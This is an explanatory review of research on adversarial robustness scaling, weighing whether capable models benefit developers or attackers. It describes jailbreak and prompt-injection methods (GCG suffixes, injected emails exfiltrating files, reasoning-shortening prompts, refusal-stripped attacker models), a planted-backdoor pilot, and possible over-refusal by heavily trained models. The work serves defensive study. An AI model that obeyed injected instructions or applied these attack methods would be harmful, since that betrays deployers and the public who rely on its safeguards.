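# If more capable AI models gain more from robustness training, do developers or attackers benefit?

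## What could developers and attackers each gain from a more capable model?

Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, train them to refuse certain requests and to keep to the task their operator has set. Robustness is how well that training holds when someone deliberately tries to defeat it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the field with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, says that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things.

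Models have become more capable, which helps both developers and attackers. A more capable model may learn more from each attack its developer includes in training. It also helps attackers who use it to search for weaknesses in other models, and attackers gain more when the model they compromise is more capable. Whether developers or attackers benefit more depends on how large these effects are and who is able to use them.

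A company about to release a new model might spend weeks attacking it and retraining it on the attacks that worked, and find that it learns to resist them faster than its predecessor did. Meanwhile, another firm might release a slightly weaker model that anyone can download. Someone who wants the company's model to help with a bank break-in could then use the weaker model to write attacks against it. Both the company and the attacker would have a better model than they had a year earlier, and it isn't obvious whose improvement would matter more. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use downloadable models to find flaws in similar models that a company keeps to itself.

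### Terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work on only a single question, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this "indirect prompt injection" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", where the attacker is the person using the model.

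The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks, or of test requests, on which the attack works. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) counts only cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, since otherwise a wrong answer might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. Some developers instead report whether an attacker got through within ten attempts. If one attempt in twenty works and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 40% of the time, so the same model can have a reported rate of 5% or 40% depending on the method.

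Adversarial training means training a model on attacks found against it, so that it resists them and similar ones. Howe and colleagues do this in a loop. They attack the current model on a random batch of examples, add the attacked examples to a growing pool, and train the model on a mixture drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They then repeat the process with the updated model, so each round targets the weaknesses left by the last. The method needs specific examples of failure, and attackers keep finding failures that nobody has trained against, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe it as a game of cat and mouse.

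Adversarial training is one kind of fine-tuning, which is further training of a model after its main training run. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model through a service, while anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. There are also levels of access between these two (Bengio and colleagues list seven levels in all). For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, and NIST classes that ability together with possession of the weights as "model control".

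An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target's weights, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST defines white-box more strictly, requiring full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It calls anything between white-box and black-box "gray-box", which includes attacks by someone who knows the weights but not the training data. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, so many attacks that researchers call white-box would be gray-box under NIST's definition.

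### Where the gain can go

The developer's gain, or defence-side gain, is the extra robustness that a more capable model gets from a given amount of defensive effort. Its size depends on how effort is measured, because a round of training takes more computing on a large model than on a small one. A gain that looks large per training example could be small, or negative, per dollar.

The attack-side gain is the extra success an attacker gets from using a more capable model to find attacks. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the attacking model and the target, which are usually different models. Developers can also use a more capable model to find attacks on their own systems before release.

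A successful attack on a more capable model can also give the attacker more. Jailbreaking a weak model may produce little more than a library would, while jailbreaking a stronger one could produce a plan for a break-in. If the model is an agent, meaning it can browse the web or run commands, an attacker who takes it over can make it do those things. Howe and colleagues note in passing that larger models are more desirable targets because they are more capable.

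A rough way to combine these is to multiply the chance that an attack works by what a success is worth. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that 10 in 100 attempts succeed against the old model and each success is worth one unit to the attacker. Against the new model, only 5 in 100 succeed, but each is worth three units. The attacker's total gain per 100 attempts rises from 10 units to 15, even though the developer has halved the success rate. A falling success rate therefore doesn't establish that the developer is gaining. Multiplying is the wrong calculation for harms where the attacker needs only a single set of instructions. The relevant quantity is then the number of attempts needed for the first success, which in this example doubles from about 10 to about 20.

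Who has a hand on each of these depends heavily on whether the weights are public.

| Part of the gain | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness bought by training | The developer trains it in and can patch it for every user after release | The developer trains it in before release; after that, anyone with a copy can keep it or try to train it out |
| Power to find attacks | The attacker chooses the attacking model but usually works black-box, with the provider able to watch and to close accounts | The attacker works white-box on private machines, with no one watching |
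| Value of a successful attack | The developer can withhold abilities, or offer them only to some customers | The developer's say ends at release; before that, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data |

Releases in the open-weight column are hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but motivated people will still find a copy if someone has stored or rehosted it. The closed column assumes that the weights stay with the developer. Someone who stole them could use the model as if it were open-weight, and it would probably be better than the open-weight models available to the public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

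The developer of a closed model also has some influence, not shown in the table, over how much attackers gain. If the best model for helping to write attacks is closed, an attacker has to either get past its safeguards or use a weaker model that anyone can download. The further the downloadable models lag behind, the more protection this gives.

### Who attacks, and whom the defence serves

Robustness covers two very different situations, which discussions often conflate. In the first, a user tries to make the model misbehave, for example by rephrasing a request for help with a poison until the model complies. NIST calls this aim misuse enablement, because the attacker is trying to get around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. In the second, the person or firm running the model is honest and an outsider attacks it. For example, a company's assistant reads an incoming email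 that contains hidden instructions and sends a customer file to a stranger. NIST would count that as an integrity violation or a privacy compromise. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command.

Open weights affect jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. A user who wants misbehaviour can try to retrain the model until it stops refusing, and how well trained defences survive that is a separate question. An honest deployer, meaning a person or firm that runs a model in a product and wants it to resist outsiders, has no reason to remove the robustness the developer trained in, so it stays in place. But outsiders can download the same weights and practise attacks on them. One open-weight release can therefore leave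 deployers better protected than before while making misuse easier, so evidence about jailbreaks should not stand in for evidence about prompt injection.

Some cases fall between the two. A customer who gets an airline's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions is a user who types the attack directly. But an honest airline runs the system, so the customer has about as much control over it as the outsider with the email.

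"The defender" is also several parties. NIST notes that different organisations often train a model, deploy it and build applications on it. The developer wants a model that sells and does not embarrass it. The deployer wants a product that outsiders cannot hijack, at a tolerable price, and may be annoyed by safeguards that interfere with ordinary work. For example, a firm that sells note-taking software to doctors has little use for a model that refuses questions about overdoses. The public bears much of the harm from misuse but has no direct say in how much anyone spends on preventing it.

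These interests can diverge even when everyone means well. If the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it can fix the model for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues stress, cannot make anyone install it, and firms that build on the old version inherit its weaknesses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of AI and cyberattacks on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, makes the related point that findings in the defender's favour rest on the assumption that defenders invest. If they spend nothing, some amount of spending will be enough for an attacker to succeed.

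### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war have long studied the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend to win for each dollar the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, and asked which way it moves.

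Their example nearest to the present subject is the search for unknown vulnerabilities in software. Suppose a system has N holes. The attacker spends enough effort to find A of them, the defender spends enough to find D and patches those, and neither side's finds depend on the other's. The expected number of holes that the attacker can still use is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

If there are ten holes and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable holes on average when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. As both sides find more holes, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion, where a defender with enough troops can close the gaps in its front.

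Defenders' eventual advantage depends on the number of holes being limited, so that they can find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe see a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find large majorities of the holes faster than new ones appear. It is far from clear that language models meet this condition, since there may be no practical limit to the ways of phrasing a jailbreak, and each new model may bring weaknesses of its own. However, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same holes, which may well happen if a developer and an attacker search with similar models.

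*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a later model of cybersecurity, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It compares what an extra unit of AI investment does for the attacker and for the defender. The defender can start with the advantage, but its lead can shrink as it invests more. This is because part of the attacker's return comes from eroding defences, and that part grows from zero as the defender builds more of them. Both papers rely on assumptions about networks and software, and neither can settle the question for language models.

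Howe and colleagues made the idea measurable by asking how much more computing an attacker needs to keep the same attack success rate each time the developer doubles the computing used for adversarial training. If the attacker needs less than double, the attacker has the advantage at that model size. They also ask whether attackers need more computing as models get larger, which matters more in the long run.

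Any such figure describes one contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that a balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so a user trying to jailbreak a closed model and an outsider trying to hijack a deployer's assistant need separate figures. The measure of success is also a choice. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that an invasion could be scored by the area captured or by the economic value of that area. An attack success rate is like the area captured, since it measures how often attacks succeed but leaves out how much more each success may be worth when the model is more capable.

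## Do more capable models gain more from robustness training?

Howe and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test of whether larger models gain more from adversarial training. They posted results for one family of models in 2024 and added a second family for the 2025 paper. Their larger models needed fewer training examples but more computing to become robust, and they mostly kept their initial lead over smaller models instead of extending it.

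### The experiment

One of the two families is Pythia, ten open models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of text. In the form the experiment used, they range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, or weights. The other family is Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which is newer and much stronger. The experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Pythia allows cleaner comparisons because its models differ in little apart from size, while Qwen2.5 is closer to what companies deploy.

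Most of the tests used classifiers, which pick one of two labels instead of writing text. Howe and colleagues gave them six tasks: deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two conversations shows the more helpful assistant, which shows the more harmless one, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. A classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong, and even the smallest models did well on most of these tasks before any attack. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 wrote answers to harmful questions, and a separate model judged whether they refused. Only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the questions before any attack, which left few sizes to compare.

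At classifying spam, the smallest Pythia model was right at least 98% of the time and the largest at least 99%, so the larger model was hardly better at the task. The experiment therefore tests the effect of size rather than capability, although larger models are usually more capable.

The researchers used three attacks that normally add a short string to the end of the text. RandomToken, a crude baseline, tries random strings. GCG, the strongest of the three, is a white-box attack that uses the target's weights to guide its search. BEAST is a black-box search, which they ran at a weak but fast setting. An attacker can run any of these attacks for longer, so the researchers could measure the attacker's effort by the amount of computation used.

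### Size on its own

Without training against attacks, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

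The Qwen2.5 chat models were the exception, with each larger model resisting GCG better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because Alibaba had already given these models safety training, and the larger ones had learned more from it. That would support the idea that more capable models gain more from training, but nobody outside Alibaba controlled how much safety training each size received.

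Other work on size is just as mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of one reward model, a type of model that scores text and often guides the training of other models. None had any known adversarial training. The middle size, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, and one attack worked more often as size increased. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists earlier jailbreak studies with conflicting results. In one, chat models became harder to attack as size increased from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no link with size between 7 and 70 billion. A third filled the prompt with examples of bad behaviour and found that it took fewer examples to jailbreak larger models.

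The attacker's returns were much more regular. When Howe and colleagues plotted success against the attacker's computing, the points fell close to a line of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log C + b,

where p is the attack success rate, C is the computing spent on the attack, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. While p is small, this means that success grows roughly as C to the power a. If a were 1, for example, doubling the computing would take an attacker from 1% to about 2%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra effort bought the attacker less, though this didn't hold for every task and attack. An attacker could thus buy success at a fairly predictable price, whereas a developer who only made the model bigger couldn't count on getting any robustness in return.

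### What training adds

Each round of the training loop described earlier adds 200 attacked examples to the pool, and the model then trains on 1,000 examples. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and those the model handles worst, and the rest are ordinary examples that keep the model competent at its task. Weak attacks stop succeeding as the model improves, so the researchers gradually raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training. For the main tests, they attacked saved versions of the model on 500 separate examples using 128 GCG steps, twice the most used in training.

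Robustness training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, and so with fewer training examples, but they used more compute in total because each round required more.

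Canale quantified this trade-off by reanalysing the public data from the spam task, using a method registered in advance and eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters. The analysis measured the computing and training examples each model needed before attack success fell to 10% and stayed there. The computing needed grew as N to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters, while the number of training examples fell as N to the power −0.42. A Pythia model's original training run uses computing proportional to N, so the computing for defence, as a share of that run, fell as N to the power −0.40. For a model ten times larger, the fits imply the following.

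| Effort needed to bring attack success down to 10% | Compared with a model a tenth of the size |
|---|---|
| Training examples | About 38% as many |
| Computing | About 4 times as much |
| Computing as a share of the original training run | About 40% as large |

All three rows come from the same experiments. For someone paying only for the defence, larger models are more expensive. For a company that has already paid for the original training run, the defence adds proportionally less to the bill as models get larger, about 0.3% for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest in Canale's analysis. Three of the four classification tasks in the reanalysis gave the same result, and the fourth, word lengths, was inconclusive.

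To use similar amounts of computing at each size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, so the attack strengthened much more slowly for the small ones. Canale suspects that this inflated the computing the small models needed and made size look more helpful than it was. The four smallest models shared a training recipe, but they cover too narrow a range of sizes to settle the question.

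Large models need fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but that doesn't show that they learn more from each attack. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates, regardless of where they started. A large model can still need fewer examples if it starts out more robust. Suppose the attack success rate starts at 90% for a small model and 60% for a large one, and each round of training divides the odds of success by three. The small model gets down to 10% after four rounds. The large one is at about 14% after two rounds and about 5% after three, so it needs one round fewer, even though both learn at the same rate. If each round takes ten times as much compute on the large model, it needs 30 units of compute to get to 10% or lower, while the small model needs 4.

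Canale found something similar in a separate pilot on ordinary faults, rather than attacks, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models needed far fewer examples to correct false answers, but they also gave far fewer false answers to begin with (12% for the largest, against 53% for the smallest). When the target was to halve each model's own starting error, the exponent for computing rose from 0.09 to 0.57, so much of the larger models' advantage had come from starting closer to the goal. This head start still helps a developer with a fixed target, but it gives no reason to expect the gap between large and small models to widen with more training.

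### Attacks that training did not include

Developers rarely know which attacks a model will face after release, so Howe and colleagues tested whether models trained on one attack could resist others. Training on GCG also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack, and against a stronger version of GCG. In both cases, model size made little difference to how well the protection carried over.

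Smaller models gained more than larger ones when they were trained on a weak attack and tested on a strong one. Training on the weak attack, RandomToken, cut the success rate of the strong one, GCG, from above 95% to below 75% on small models but helped larger models little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from simply seeing that some texts end in gibberish. Larger models had apparently learned this already and needed harder attacks to improve further. In Canale's reanalysis, even the best model trained on RandomToken failed on 15% to 35% of examples under GCG, depending on the task. Developers of more capable models may therefore need stronger attacks to train them on.

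Larger models did have an advantage when Howe and colleagues moved the attack string slightly. In training it always came at the end of the text. When they inserted it nine-tenths of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model of any size held up reliably, though they ran that test with only one random seed because of its cost. They think larger models might cope with attacks that differ more from those in training, with each increase in difference requiring more scale. The result with the string at the start is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with scale not helping at all against some kinds of attack.

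The change from suffix to prefix is small compared with what real attackers can do, such as rephrase a request, split it up or wrap it in a story. In another test from Canale's pilot, knowing what to train against mattered far more than model size. The test used Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, each with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every size, but when the examples lacked the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes. A backdoor is different from a jailbreak, though, and this one sat in a frozen add-on that the training couldn't edit.

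### The balance of spending

Howe and colleagues plotted the computing that attackers need against the computing that developers use for adversarial training. Each model size has its own curve, which shows how much computing per example the GCG attack needs to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 means that doubling the computing used for training also doubles the computing needed for the attack.

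The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers had the advantage. As an illustration, if the slope were 0.6, the attacker's cost would grow in proportion to the developer's spending raised to the power 0.6. (The match with Canale's exponent is a coincidence, as his describes how the cost of defence changes with model size.) Doubling the defence budget would make attacks only about 1.5 times as expensive. The developer would have to spend about 3.2 times as much to double the attacker's cost, and about 46 times as much to raise it tenfold. The slopes were even less favourable to developers when the attack differed from the one used in training.

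However, Howe and colleagues see hope for the defender in how the curve moves as models get larger. They describe it as moving up and to the left, which means that the same amount of computing used for adversarial training forces the attacker to use more. If the movement continues, they argue, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computing than defending it. But part of the attacker's extra computing goes to running a bigger model repeatedly, which is little evidence of how well the model resists.

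The slope doesn't measure the total computing each side uses. In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), a co-author of the paper, said of the earlier Pythia results that defence took orders of magnitude more computing than attack. This is unsurprising, because the developer attacks 200 examples in every round, or 12,000 over 60 rounds, and must also train on them, whereas the plot's vertical axis counts an attack on a single example.

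The developer pays for training once and it protects every copy of the model in every conversation, while the attacker in this experiment has to start again for each example. At a 2% success rate, an attacker pays for up to 50 examples per success, and someone who wants thousands of successes has to repeat that thousands of times. If training costs a million times as much as one attack, the attackers' combined spending passes the developer's after a million attacks, which a popular service could conceivably face. A universal jailbreak would change this, because an attacker could also pay once and then use or share the result indefinitely.

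Gleave also pointed out that the leading developers have far more compute than his nonprofit, FAR.AI, so needing several orders of magnitude more of it may not matter much to them. He called adversarial training "low hanging fruit" for such companies, although he thought it would have to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be a really viable defence. Canale's figure of 0.03% of the original training run supports the idea that these developers can supply the compute, at least for one narrow task and one attack. If full robustness required a separate effort of that size for each of a thousand tasks or attacks, the total would be 30% of the original run, a substantial amount even for a leading developer.

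In the same talk, Gleave said that the balance favoured attackers and didn't change much with scale, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. The later paper's forecast is more optimistic, but it compares only costs and leaves out the value of a successful exploit.

### How far the trend might reach

The largest adversarially trained model in these experiments had 11.6 billion parameters, and the largest from the more modern Qwen2.5 family had 7 billion. Extending the curves to the models that leading companies sell assumes that the curves keep their shape over a much larger range. Canale gives a reason to doubt this. The cost of making a model safe may be the sum of several costs that grow at different rates, and the fastest-growing one would eventually make up most of the total, even if it is barely noticeable in small models.

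For example, suppose the cost of defence is 100 × n^0.4 + n^1.2, where n is a model's size as a multiple of the smallest model's. From n = 1 to n = 100, the cost rises about 9-fold, and a researcher who studied only these models would estimate an exponent of about 0.47. From n = 100 to n = 10,000, the cost rises 76-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.94. In the spam data, the exponent seemed to increase with model size, but the evidence fell just short of conventional statistical significance. In Canale's pilot on ordinary faults, most of the advantage came from the smaller models, and near 72 billion parameters the cost of correction may have been growing about as fast as model size.

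These results are for classifiers, so they apply directly to some real safeguards, such as the classifiers companies use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. But a chatbot itself faces harder judgments than a spam filter, which has one right answer per email. It has to tell a nurse's question about overdoses from a poisoner's, and attackers can exploit the uncertainty. Gleave suggested that scale may reduce one kind of weakness and increase another. He expected that enough adversarial training would stop gibberish suffixes from working on a model that represents its input well. Jailbreaks that work more like persuasion, by drawing the model into a role, might become more effective as models pick up more subtle patterns from their data.

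*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) offers some support for the idea that the type of attack matters. It compares chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a standard set of harmful requests. From the smallest model to the largest, exploitability per unit of attack computing fell 19.7-fold for GCG but only 2.6-fold for another jailbreak method. Much of the fall for GCG may reflect the extra computing needed to run the largest model, which has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. The comparison also takes Alibaba's safety training as given, so it can't isolate what a larger model gains from a fixed amount of adversarial training. Canale, reviewing the literature in October 2026, found no paper that directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size.

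Finally, the balance plot covers only one defence against one attack. Howe and colleagues note that adversarial training can find its examples with less compute by searching the model's internal representations instead of text, and that this might shift the slope in the defender's favour. Companies also combine training with other safeguards. The attack method changed only in how long it ran, so the plot doesn't show what happens when attackers use a more capable model to write their attacks.

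### Reasoning at answer time

More capable models may also resist attacks better by reasoning for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developer can control how much of this they do. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from OpenAI, where the lead authors worked. They did no adversarial training for the attacks in the study, so any improvement came from longer reasoning alone.

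In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer. The attacker succeeded more often with more effort. But when the attacker filled the section with examples, the success rate for any fixed amount of effort fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings of a simple prompt injection test, in which a web page contained instructions to output a particular word. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas many other defences reduce it.

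The results were much weaker for misuse. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking model up to 25 attempts to get useful answers to harmful questions, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. They attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule correctly, but it can't resolve that ambiguity. The attacker would remove the harmful purpose and ask for general information, which OpenAI's policy might well allow. That may be a fair defence of the model, but the attacker still gets the information.

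People had more trouble than the attacking model did. Forty human testers tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, around 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the testers reused prompts that had worked at one level, the prompts succeeded 36% of the time on the lowest level and 19% on the highest. Doubling the attacker's work is a real gain, but one person can still make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

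Attackers can also interfere with the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the model think less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on the larger o1-preview. They also found that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks on the model were more likely to succeed when its reasoning was unusually long than when it was typical. In those cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Unlike with training, the developer or deployer pays for extra reasoning every time the model answers, but can save the longest reasoning for tasks where a mistake would be serious.

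Robustness training and extra reasoning may reinforce each other. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training brings more attacks within that range, so a model that is already robust should gain more from longer reasoning. The paper reports results consistent with this across several models and types of attack. If the proposal is right, a developer who uses both methods gains more than the sum of their separate benefits, while extra reasoning does little for a model with weak defences.

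That might explain why some researchers have found the opposite of what OpenAI did. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all harmful requests either way. With one published jailbreak, turning reasoning on lowered the refusal rate from 92% to 57% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and from 95% to 71% for Zhipu's GLM-4.6. The drops were smaller with two other jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues think a long chain of reasoning draws the model's attention away from the original request.

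The paper's broader claim, that robustness collapses with deeper reasoning, rests partly on a different test, which added distracting text to maths problems and measured the share of its accuracy that each model lost. Qwen3-14B lost 9% of its accuracy without reasoning and 33% with the most reasoning. But its accuracy started much higher with reasoning, so it still solved more of the problems with distracting text that way (32.9%) than without reasoning (28.8%). The larger relative loss therefore coincided with better absolute performance. The fall in refusals doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

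These results probably differ from OpenAI's for several reasons. Zaremba and colleagues got their best results on tasks with an explicit rule and a clear right answer, and saw little benefit on the kind of harmful request that Wu and colleagues used. The companies may also have given their models different amounts of safety training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) surveys technical reports and lists a safety evaluation for o1 but none for Qwen3.

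Kini and colleagues mainly studied another risk, which is that an ordinary chat model may become less robust when a developer trains it further to turn it into a reasoning model. When they compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from, average accuracy on one maths benchmark had risen from 49.8% to 70.8%. But in models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, the share of attacks that failed on a set of adversarial prompts had dropped from 80% to 20%. The drop came from the training itself, which changed how the models responded, rather than from the length of their reasoning. Robustness therefore doesn't automatically survive a gain in capability, and a developer who makes a model robust and then trains it to reason better may have to repeat the robustness training.

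## Does a more capable attacker cancel the target's advantage?

Howe and colleagues strengthened their attacks only by running the same search for longer. An attacker can also switch to a more capable model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how much this helps by having language models of different abilities attack one another. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable model therefore starts with an advantage over its attackers, but loses most of it once they get an equally capable model.

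### The experiment

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, ideally before a malicious attacker does. Much of it is done by people who type requests to a chatbot and reword them when it refuses. Panfilov and colleagues used four attack methods in which a language model does this instead of a person. These methods use ordinary language, unlike GCG, which adds gibberish strings. The researchers tested more than 600 of the 638 possible pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets.

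They first removed the attacker models' refusals, because a strong model that refused to attack would have looked like a weak attacker. Anyone can attempt this on a model whose weights are public.

The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection. Attackers had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the attack success rate here is the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked.

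MMLU-Pro scores served as the measure of general ability. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam that covers 14 subjects, from physics to law. Most questions have ten options, so a model that guesses gets about 10% right. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score.

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, covered more than 500 pairs and had a bolder title, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). "Trends" is probably a better word than "Scaling Laws", because the 600 pairs reuse the same 22 attackers and so are not independent pieces of evidence. One unusually persuasive attacker would affect the results for nearly every target.

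### The gap formula

To compare the two models' abilities, Panfilov and colleagues used the same transformation that Howe and colleagues applied to attack success, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). They define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The gap is zero when the models have equal scores and negative when the target is ahead. The transformation stretches differences near the top of the exam, where going from 90% to 95% means halving the errors. For the median target, the success rate s is then roughly

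logit(s) = 1.73 × gap + 0.79.

The paper gives the constant as −0.79, but a plus sign fits its other results better. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line to each target separately, 19 of 23 targets had a positive constant, with a few outliers left out. With a minus sign, the success rate between equally capable models would be 31% instead of 69%. All the other rates would also be lower, but they would rise and fall in the same way.

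The formula is easier to interpret using odds. A model that scores 0.85 has odds of about 5.7 to 1 of getting a question right. If the attacker and target have the same odds, the odds of a successful attack are about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. Each time the target's odds double relative to the attacker's, the odds of a successful attack fall by a factor of about 3.3.

Suppose a company releases a model that scores 0.85 when the best model available to attackers scores 0.62. The logits are 1.735 and 0.490, so the gap is −1.245. Multiplying by 1.73 and adding 0.79 gives −1.36, which corresponds to a success rate of about 20%. If attackers then get a model that also scores 0.85, the gap is zero and the success rate rises to 69%, even though the target hasn't changed. The table gives the formula's results for a few other pairs.

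| Attacker's score | Success against a target at 0.62 | Success against a target at 0.85 | Success against a target at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.62 | 69% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.78 | 89% | 49% | 31% |
| 0.85 | 95% | 69% | 50% |

The attacker can recover most of the loss without fully catching up. An attacker at 0.78 succeeds on about half the requests against the target at 0.85. A firm that keeps an old model in service does worse than one that upgrades, since the success rate against a target at 0.62 rises from 69% to 95% as attackers improve.

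If attackers always stay the same distance behind on the logit scale, their success rate stays the same however capable both models become. In the example, it would remain at 20%. To reduce it to 5% against an attacker that scores 0.62, the company would need a model that scores about 0.93. A developer's protection therefore depends on how long attackers take to catch up.

A target with a 20% attack success rate is also less safe than it might seem, because an attacker can keep trying. If every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, 20% within 25 attempts would mean that about 0.9% of single attempts worked, against about 4.5% for the attacker at 0.85. The weaker attacker would then need about 130 attempts per request to match the stronger one's 25. Attempts take little effort, so that would be a modest obstacle. In practice, some requests are probably much harder than others,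 and a weak attacker may never succeed on those.

### Does the target's ability cause its resistance?

The formula gives the attacker's and target's abilities equal and opposite effects, but the evidence for the attacker's effect is better. When Panfilov and colleagues fit a line to a single target, the target's score doesn't change, so the slope measures only the effect of improving the attacker. More capable targets gain at the same rate only if the constant is about the same for every target. If it tended to be higher for more capable targets, they would gain less than the formula implies.

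The more capable targets are mostly newer, and their developers had more experience of jailbreaks and often put more effort into safety training. Some of the resistance that the formula predicts from a target's capability might therefore come from that extra effort. The Pythia experiment avoided this problem by giving every model size the same kind of training, and the larger models didn't improve any faster than the smaller ones. Nobody has held safety training constant across models from many companies.

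Four early Llama models, released by Meta, were far more robust than their exam scores predict. An attacker using a formula based on the capability gap, fitted to the other targets, would have expected them to be easy to attack. They were probably more robust because Meta had put unusual effort into training them to refuse. If so, safety effort can outweigh a large disadvantage in capability.

It isn't clear what drawbacks came with that robustness. HarmBench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refuses anything faintly suspicious also does well on it. If the robust models also refuse harmless requests, a developer whose customers complain about refusals might not want to take the same approach. Four models from one company are also too few to show how much extra effort makes up for a given amount of capability.

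Even so, the outliers matter for who benefits, because if ability alone determined resistance, a developer could do little except stay ahead. The Llama results suggest that developers can also lower the constant in the formula, and that some protection remains when the attacker's model catches up. For example, lowering the constant from 0.79 to −1.21 would cut the success rate between equally capable models from 69% to 23%. The slope would be unchanged, so attackers would still gain from each improvement, but from a lower starting point.

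### What makes a model a good attacker

Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's exam scores in the social sciences predict its success better than its scores in other subjects. That makes some sense, since these attacks work by persuasion, and knowing psychology might help with that. The researchers therefore recommend that companies measure and limit their models' ability to persuade and manipulate.

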